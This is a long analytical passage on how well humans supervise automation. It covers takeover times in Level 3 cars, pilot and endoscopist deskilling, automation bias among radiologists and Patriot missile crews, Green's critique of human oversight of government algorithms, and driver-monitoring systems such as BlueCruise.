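The European results are too recent to decide the matter. EVwire (2026) reported that Tesla recorded no highway collisions with FSD over 41.9 million kilometres in five countries between 10 April and 26 July 2026. At the rate for manually driven Teslas, it would have recorded about nine. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres of all kinds of driving. The highway figure is unlikely to be due to luck, but European drivers choose when to use FSD, and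 many were in their first weeks with it, when groups A and B in the Volvo trial were still watching closely.

Tesla could find out by offering FSD free for a year to a random selection of owners who do not have it, then comparing all crashes in that group with those among owners who did not get the offer, whether or not the system was on. The choice of easy miles and the five-second rule would no longer bias the result. If the offer reduced airbag crashes by 15%, a trial with about 130,000 cars in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. Tesla has more than three million cars on American roads.

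## Taking back control at short notice

A Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching the road, so his safety depends on how well he can take over when the system hands back the driving. The system signals the handover with a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on the display. The time budget is the interval between the request and the moment the system reaches its limit, such as a closed lane or the end of the roads it can handle. In that interval the driver has to regain situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

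*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. The rest of the time budget is the "takeover buffer". A driver who responds in three seconds to a request with a seven-second budget has four seconds left to deal with the problem.

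### From the alarm to a steady car

Suppose our commuter is reading a magazine in a Level 3 car when the system detects that his lane is closed ahead and issues a takeover request. He first has to notice the request, which is easier if it comes with a sound or a seat vibration than if it only appears on a display. Then he looks up at the road and the mirrors while he puts down the magazine and moves his hands and feet to the controls. Moving his arms may take longer than perceiving and processing the request.

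Next the driver has to understand what he sees. His lane ends, and a van in the next lane is coming up faster than he is. He decides to brake and let it pass instead of pulling out in front of it. He acts by pressing the pedal, and the experimenter stops timing. But he still has to stabilise the car by controlling his braking, finding a gap and settling into the new lane. He may also be unsure how much of the driving he has taken back. In *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, Kim (2024) also found this form of mode confusion among drivers on real roads.

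These steps overlap, and a driver can skip some of them. If the commuter is startled and jerks the wheel before he checks the mirror, his takeover time will be short, but the takeover may be unsafe.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The paper also compares conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

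| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget, compared with a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and unoccupied | +1.19 s (few studies) |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
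| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s (few studies) |

Drivers took longer to take back control when they were given more time. Takeover time therefore depends on both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to. The average of nearly 20 seconds came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator study of unhurried takeovers. Twenty-six people travelled at 70 mph on a motorway and either monitored the automation or read. The system prompted them to take over at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, with no emergency. The median time was 4.46 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.06 seconds for those reading *National Geographic*, according to *Drivers Slower to Take Over in Automated Cars* (Meier,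 2017). The slowest response, from a driver who was not reading, took 25.7 seconds. He may not have needed that long, since there was no danger in waiting, but the result shows how far one driver may be from the median, even with plenty of recent practice.

The experiments may make drivers look quicker to take over than they are on the road. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In many, the same person took over repeatedly, and the averages left out people who never responded. The sessions were also too short to give drivers much opportunity to become drowsy. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, calculated a median driving time of 36 minutes, including practice.

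The figures from real roads come from a different kind of driver, one whose job was to watch for trouble. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported from tests of automated cars, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

Average response times also hide the slow responses that cause crashes, because the distribution has a long tail of drivers who need far more time than the mean. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget, because a crash may depend on an extremely rare case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

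### Why a quick response can be a poor one

Drivers who have less time to take over respond sooner, but they also have less time to look and understand the situation. In 2013 Gold and colleagues gave distracted drivers in a simulator five or seven seconds to take over. Those with five seconds acted faster but took over less well. Zhang and colleagues cite this and other studies in which short notice or a high mental workload led to quick but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering.

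The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) quotes Eriksson's warning that designers who apply the lead time of about seven seconds from emergency studies to routine handovers could cause drivers to swerve or brake harshly for no good reason. Hard braking may be the right response in an emergency, but at a planned motorway exit it would create an unnecessary danger for the cars behind.

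The evidence on takeover quality is weaker than the evidence on takeover time. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments and included measures of both when and how well drivers took over. It found only weak evidence that giving drivers less time to take over impairs their performance. Displays that gave drivers extra information during the takeover made no difference in the forms tested so far.

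Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the time budget for a takeover exceeds the time the driver needs, then get worse if the budget becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may treat an early request as a false alarm. The researchers therefore want the budget to vary with the driver and the situation, but nobody has yet shown that a car can predict a particular driver's takeover time well enough to do this.

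### Why studies disagree about distraction

Distraction slows drivers' takeover considerably in some experiments and hardly at all in others. One reason is that different distractions, such as a handheld phone, a film on a fixed screen or a radio programme, interfere with different steps of the takeover. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, separated the effects of these features in a meta-analysis restricted to Level 3 automation. Needing to put something down lengthened takeover time by 0.63 standard deviations, while a visual task lengthened it by 0.33 compared with a non-visual one. Experiments that use a tablet mounted on the dashboard therefore leave out the larger of these two delays.

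Researchers also disagree about which mental demands matter. Weaver and DeLucia found that a task degrades takeovers more when it draws on the same resources as driving. Shi and Bengler found that drivers take over slightly sooner after a task that uses mental processes similar to those of driving. Both results can be true, because a game that requires watching moving shapes may keep the relevant processes active while keeping the player's eyes off the road. Shi and Bengler's effect was tiny, at about a tenth of a standard deviation, and they measured only takeover time, whereas Weaver and DeLucia also measured takeover quality.

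In a half-hour experiment, a driver without a task is usually fresh and expects something to happen. After two hours on a real motorway, the same driver might be half asleep, and one who has been reading might be more alert. Short experiments don't test this, so they are poor evidence that a Level 3 driver would be safer with nothing to do.

### Ten seconds at 120 km/h

At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres every second. The table converts some of the times above into distances, assuming the car stays at that speed.

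| Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s, a fairly quick takeover | 42 m | 83 m |
| 6.06 s, Eriksson and Stanton's median for readers | 101 m | 202 m |
| 7 s, a common time budget in experiments | 117 m | 233 m |
| 10 s | 167 m | 333 m |
| 25.7 s, their slowest response | 428 m | 857 m |

These distances are more dangerous if the car can no longer drive itself. A car that still can may cover 333 metres of motorway without incident while the driver puts his magazine away, but even 83 metres may be too far if the car has already lost track of the lane.

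UN Regulation 157, the international approval standard for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires the car to keep driving after a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system must start a "minimal risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². If there is a severe fault, the manoeuvre may start at once.

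A car travelling at 120 km/h that waits ten seconds after the takeover request and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs another 8.3 seconds and 139 metres to stop, so it covers about 472 metres in total. At 60 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allowed when countries adopted it in 2020, the total is about 201 metres. An amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, so the car has to detect situations it can't handle from much further away.

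For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires the request to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For an unplanned event, the request must come as soon as the system detects it, which may leave much less than 472 metres. If a collision is imminent, for example with a lorry standing just ahead, the car must brake or steer by itself.

Ten seconds is longer than most average takeover times. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise suggested that ten seconds might be adequate, and that less than seven was too short for a fully distracted driver. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest participant would have needed longer. Under the regulation, though, the car brakes if the driver is slow to respond, which is much better than a car that just stops steering. The remaining danger is that a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle to other traffic.

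### When no request comes

All of this helps only if the system detects that it can't cope. The essential difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is that Level 3 relies on the system, rather than the driver, to detect all but the most obvious failures.

In a hypothetical set of 100 dangerous situations that a car cannot handle, its system recognises 95 and asks the driver to take over. If drivers respond well to 98% of these requests, about two of the 95 situations end in an accident. The other five are silent failures, in which the system makes no request. A driver who is reading will probably miss all five, bringing the total to about seven accidents. Drivers who responded well to every request would reduce the total only to five. A system that recognised 99 situations would reduce it to about three with the same drivers as before.

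The same car could be safer at Level 2. If an attentive driver catches four of the five silent failures and responds equally well to the requests, only about three situations end badly. Level 3 removes this second check by allowing the driver to read, so a manufacturer should not offer it unless its system misses very little. As we have seen, however, a Level 2 driver may not stay that attentive.

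De Winter and colleagues doubt that the usual experiments represent failures in which the automation issues no takeover request. Drivers had received a request in 93% of the takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected. But humans took over on their own initiative in about three-quarters of 159,840 disengagements of self-driving test cars in the United States. De Winter and colleagues conclude that safety drivers step in before the automation has recognised a problem. Some of these drivers may have been overcautious, and the system might have issued a request or coped if they had waited, so we can't infer from this figure how many failures would have occurred without a request. Still, in the Autopilot crashes that De Winter and colleagues mention, the system failed to detect the hazard and issued no request.

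Critics also question the standard scenario. A seven-second warning of an obstacle at 120 km/h requires a sensor that can reliably detect it from 233 metres away, and they ask why a car with such a sensor doesn't brake. Part of the answer is that a system may recognise roadworks without being able to find a way through them, and that a car that brakes for everything it does not understand would also be dangerous. But the objection is strong for a plain obstacle in the lane. The critics also point out that designers could give 20 seconds or more of warning for roadworks and exits that are already on the map.

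Two of the three critics had produced takeover studies themselves, and admit they did so enthusiastically. Their criticism does not undermine the basic findings about hands, eyes and urgency, many of which match older research on braking. But it means that hundreds of measured takeover times are of little use for understanding failures in which the driver gets no warning.

### When the skill has faded

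A supervisor can get a clear request to take over, have plenty of time and still fail because he can no longer do the job well. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators. The prediction can be tested on airline pilots, who fly by hand for only a small part of most flights.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a simulated landing approach by hand. Their precision was closely related to recent practice, and long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Schooler and two colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising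 that an instrument had failed.

The two studies differ less than they seem to, because a pilot can fly less precisely than he used to and still fly acceptably. The loss of mental skills is more serious for a takeover, because even a pilot who can hold a heading perfectly is in trouble if he doesn't realise that his displayed airspeed is wrong.

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had to take back control at short notice on 1 June 2009, on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight's last minutes in its final report (2012).

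| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots remain at the controls |
| 02:10:05 | Ice crystals have blocked the speed probes, and the autopilot disconnects; one co-pilot takes over and raises the nose |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds; the aircraft climbs to about 38,000 feet and then begins to fall |
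| About 02:11:40 | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 02:11:45 | The warning stops because the measured speed is now too low for the system to accept as valid |
| About 02:12 | The co-pilot lowers the nose for a time, and the warning comes back |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the co-pilot mostly held it up. He had taken control within a second or two of the autopilot disconnecting, so he would have scored well in a takeover experiment. He then had about 45 seconds before the sustained stall warning began. The faulty speed readings lasted only about a minute.

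The crash of Air France 447 suggests that automation can leave a crew with a rare and difficult task they have never practised. It is weaker evidence that pilots forget how to fly, though it is often cited for that. The BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings there, so they can't have lost those skills. They also had bad information, since a stall warning that returns when a pilot lowers the nose makes it seem that he is making things worse.

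*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests loss of skill more directly. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. The centres still performed some colonoscopies without AI. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in these examinations and in those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

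Before the AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Neither surprise nor lack of time can explain the fall, because the doctors knew from the start that they were working without the AI and had the whole examination to look for adenomas.

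But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or do without it, so something else may have changed. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may search less carefully. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate. That is odd if the AI helps and the only change was a loss of unaided skill, and suggests the workload or the mix of patients had changed too. Three months is also a short time for very experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may have kept it but searched less actively because they had come to expect the software to point things out.

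The result for the patient is the same whether a doctor has lost the skill of finding growths or only the habit of searching for them. A doctor who has stopped searching might start again as soon as someone points this out, while one who has lost the skill needs practice. Neither is likely to notice the problem on his own, because doctors seldom learn about growths they overlooked.

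## Approving or vetoing a machine's recommendation

Many supervisors only accept or reject a machine's proposed answer, unlike a doctor who still guides the camera and searches the bowel himself while software highlights possible growths. They formally decide every case but usually follow the machine. Examples include a judge given a defendant's computed risk score and an engineer answering an AI agent's approval prompts. These supervisors don't have to keep watch for hours, since each case comes to them, but they can still approve a wrong recommendation while looking straight at it.

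### Automation bias

Automation bias, or following a machine without weighing other evidence, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice that other evidence contradicts, as when a radiologist calls a healthy woman back because the software marked a harmless shadow. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a radiologist clears a scan with a visible tumour.

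A complacent radiologist barely looks at the scan, while one with automation bias may study it for minutes and still defer to the software. Either can miss the tumour, and eye-tracking can sometimes show which problem occurred. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so part of the failure was in looking at the scan rather than judging it.

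When all the available evidence supports a machine's wrong recommendation, a careful person will approve it, so agreeing with a wrong machine is not always bias.

### Radiologists with a simulated assistant

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on next steps in care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

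| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, gave the correct category more than twice as often as the beginners, but still less than half the time.

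The radiologists also rejected good advice. The machine was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Applying the table's percentages to all 40 gives an accuracy of about 71% for the very experienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 62% for the inexperienced. The two less experienced groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion, because they missed most of the machine's errors and also rejected about a fifth of its correct answers. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable disagreements over a borderline category.

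These figures do not apply directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. The experimenters also chose its error rate. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so we don't know how they would have scored alone. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone followed the machine. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, uses a stricter test and counts automation bias only when the answer matches the machine's incorrect suggestion.

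Another study partly contradicts the finding about experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Among very experienced readers, the share was 63.3% both times. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on experts. It also concerns false alarms, which may be easier for experts to resist than omissions because a false alarm gives them a particular spot to examine and dismiss.

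### One minute to fire

Soldiers operating the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq in 2003 had much less time than a radiologist to judge a machine's recommendation. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, quotes a general who described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley explains that a Patriot battery fires only if the operator consents in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

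In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen.

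The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributory factors that the British inquiry found. The Tornado's identification system had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world instead of the known Iraqi threat. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence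 by the Patriot crew.

Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before a missile was fired. By Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false missile track on 2 April. The officer directing the battalion's batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. This order amounted to the human approval the Army had added, but the officer did not know, or did not remember, that batteries in automatic mode would then fire. One battery fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

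An Army board recommended a reprimand for this officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and says the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. But *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation of the F/A-18 case found violations of launch procedures. The public summary gave no details, so it is hard to tell how far the two accounts conflict.

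American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign, nine of which were enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights, over 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually. The board thought that running Patriot largely automatically suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, and it called for operators to have more control.

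The crew members who shot down the Tornado were only nominally in command. They had the authority to hold fire but very little information. The missing reply seemed to confirm that the target was hostile, but the computer had already used it to classify the track, so it was not independent evidence. Their ability was also limited, because their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. A minute might have been enough to consult headquarters over a good data link, but was much less useful without one.

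Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, attributes both incidents to automation bias. The Tornado is a doubtful example of automation bias in the strict sense, because nearly everything the crew could see agreed with the machine. Hawley traces the problem to earlier decisions. Tests had shown that the system misclassified targets, but this was never included in operators' training, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet when Hawley wrote in 2017, the Army had not made the training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

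### Green's case against human oversight

Civilian agencies rarely have to decide within a minute, and many governments rely on officials to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that they should not. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument can be set out in six steps:

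1. Governments let algorithms influence serious decisions, such as whether to detain someone before trial, on condition that a person has the final say or can review the result.
2. This protects people only if that person can tell good recommendations from bad ones.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably.
4. The algorithm's errors and biases therefore largely remain.
5. Meanwhile the human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look safe to adopt, and takes the blame that belongs to those who chose it.
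6. Agencies should therefore not rely on human oversight until they have evidence that it works.

The third step matters most. Green cites research finding that London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's output to its users has not helped them use it better, and has sometimes made them trust it when it was wrong. This casts doubt on one safeguard Dratsch proposed in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which was to teach users how the system reasons. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

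Judges, by contrast, often override the algorithm. In several American jurisdictions, they have frequently detained defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green counts these overrides as harmful. It is less certain that any single override is harmful, because the judge may have information the algorithm lacks, but the racial pattern is hard to defend.

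Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In another of Green's cases, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk score in sentencing partly because the judge would have passed the same sentence without it. This reasoning implies that the score was useless, and it doesn't hold if scores do change sentences.

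Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm publicly, test how people perform with it before adopting it, and get democratic approval. He does not want to ban all algorithms or let them run unsupervised.

### What a good overseer can add

Defenders of human oversight can reply that a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors still improves decisions if he rejects few good recommendations. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of its errors.

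Agencies can also choose more experienced reviewers and give them better information. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners, and the British inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Green also cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. This looks like the most promising remedy because it produces the independent judgement that approval is supposed to add, but it requires people to do the work that the machine was meant to save them.

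The reply shows that the third step is too strong if it covers every reviewer, but it doesn't support an agency that merely requires a signature. Green accepts that how good oversight can become is an open empirical question, so much of the remaining dispute is about who has the burden of proof. His position is stronger on this point because the agency can test its oversight and the person affected by the decision cannot. Even an excellent reviewer would not justify using an algorithm that is accurate but does something unjust.

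### Signs of a real approval

An approval is real if the supervisor would have refused had the recommendation been wrong in a way a competent person could see. We can't observe this in a single case, but we can find signs of it over many cases.

| What to look at | Real approval | Formal approval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | He examines evidence that could show the machine to be wrong | He sees only the recommendation, or a summary the machine produced |
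| Time per case | Enough to examine that evidence | Too little to open the file |
| Disagreement | He catches a good share of the errors, and most of his refusals are right | His refusals have little to do with the errors |
| Consequences of refusing | About as easy and safe as approving | Refusing means extra work, delay or trouble with a superior |

A doctor who signs off 200 readings in an eight-hour day has an average of at most 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. If an unaided reading takes ten minutes, the doctor cannot be fully repeating the machine's work. Smaller differences in speed are weaker evidence of reliance on the machine. The radiologists in Dratsch's study got faster as the experiment went on, perhaps because they relied more on the suggestions or just because they had practiced with the software.

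Refusing a recommendation can be more dangerous or take more work than approving it. The Patriot crew could have been hit by a missile if they had refused. Some agencies require a written justification and a superior's approval for every override, which may prevent careless refusals but also makes it easier to agree. Asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals as well would make the effort more equal.

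How often a reviewer disagrees with a machine is easy to count, but it can be a misleading sign of whether the reviewer is exercising judgment. If a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and ten are wrong, a reviewer who vetoes only those ten will agree with it 99% of the time. Green notes that British and European guidance treats a reviewer who agrees too often as a sign that the machine is really deciding alone.

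| Supervisor | Refusals | Errors caught | Good recommendations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Refuses 1% at random | 10 | 0.1 on average | 9.9 on average |
| Suspicious but unskilled | 100 | 5 | 95 |

An override rate doesn't measure how well a supervisor catches errors. Suppose a machine is wrong in 1% of cases. A perfect supervisor, who rejects only the wrong recommendations, has an override rate of 1%, and so does a supervisor who rejects 1% of recommendations at random. A suspicious supervisor might override 10% and still miss half the errors. Over a short period, we can learn little even from a rate of zero, because the machine has about a 60% chance of making no errors in 50 cases, which would leave a perfect supervisor nothing to override.

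To find out whether a supervisor's refusals are correct, an agency needs cases where it knows the right answer. It can plant wrong recommendations in a trial, as Dratsch and colleagues did, or ask a second expert to decide a random sample again without seeing the machine's answers. The second method is slow when errors are rare, since 300 cases from this machine would contain only about three errors. Planted errors give results much sooner, but the agency has to remove them before they affect anyone, and too many will make the supervisor unusually alert.

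For some decisions, nobody can establish the right answer. When a judge detains a defendant, for example, we never learn whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. The court can still check whether the judge had the file, had time to read it, and could have refused the machine's recommendation without penalty.

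## Designs that keep the supervisor attentive

A driver monitoring system estimates whether a driver is supervising the car and warns him if he seems not to be. On a motorway, this check must work within seconds, and the car's sensors can measure only outward signs of attention, such as the force of his hands on the wheel or the direction of his gaze.

### What the sensors can measure

The older method uses a sensor to detect torque, the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If the sensor registers none for a while, the system treats the driver as having let go. This can happen even when the driver's hands are resting lightly on the wheel on a straight road. The sensor also can't detect whether a driver who is gripping the wheel firmly is reading a text message.

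A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence of attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the camera works in Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. It tracks the driver's eyes and head and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, centre screen, instruments or footwell. The system counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windscreen zone.

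The crashes on Volvo's test track showed that even a perfect record of where the driver looks would be weak evidence that he will respond. Ford's camera system also isn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature monitors the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering, when he has less to keep him awake.

### Warnings, lockouts and automatic stops

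BlueCruise first warns the driver after he has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. It shows a message on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If he is already looking at the panel, the chime sounds only if he is still looking there three seconds later. If he doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning he can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane markings. Tesla's Autopilot has used a similar sequence, but it also prevented a driver who ignored every warning from using the system again on that trip.

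The early warnings suit a driver whose attention has drifted and who can recover it at once. Automatic braking is for someone who is ill or fast asleep, but it can leave the car as an obstacle in a motorway lane, as can happen when a Level 3 car stops itself. A lockout gives all the driving to a person who has just shown that he wasn't paying attention. Having to steer may restore his attention, or he may have been too tired to drive at all.

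### What drivers learned from Autopilot's reminders

To study how people respond to such warnings over time, IIHS and MIT's AgeLab followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot relied on the torque sensor alone. The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough.

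Drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ran through the whole sequence and locked the driver out. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the harshest penalty evidently did little to change that driver's habits.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%. Drivers also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing something else or with both hands off the wheel, and they let go of the wheel again sooner after the reminder stopped. Over the same period, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, and a manufacturer that tracked only this figure would conclude that its drivers had become far more attentive.

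The drivers had become better at complying because they had learned how long they had to respond and what would end the reminder. The system never required them to look at the road. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that people trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

It is harder to say whether they paid less attention overall, because the reported rise in disengagement covers only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side of them, which leaves out most of the driving. Reminders also became about half a second shorter after the first week. If that means shorter lapses, it is a gain, because longer lapses are more likely to end in a crash. IIHS concedes that the effect on safety is hard to measure, and 14 drivers are too few to put much weight on the exact percentages. The study is good evidence that fewer escalations do not prove better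 supervision.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

Drivers should find a camera-based attention check harder to pass than a torque sensor, because they at least have to look up. But two crashes in early 2024 showed that a driver could pass the check while looking up very little. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode, in which BlueCruise monitors the driver's gaze and doesn't require torque on the wheel.

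On the evening of 24 February, a man was driving on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. A woman ahead of him changed lanes to avoid a Honda stopped in the centre lane. Neither he nor his Ford braked or steered before the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver.

The car's records show where he was looking in the last five seconds.

| Glance | Where he looked | Duration |
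|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| 2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3 | Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| 4 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 5 | Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| 6 | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second according to a list in the NTSB report, or at most 0.4 seconds according to another passage. The monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Its five-second timer restarted whenever it detected a glance at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds.

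The system warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Each warning came after he had looked away for at least five seconds, so investigators calculated that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. At the second warning the Honda was about 270 metres ahead, and three seconds later he was looking at the screen again.

The other crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a motorway, according to the police, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman hit the Hyundai at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Both other drivers died. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out.

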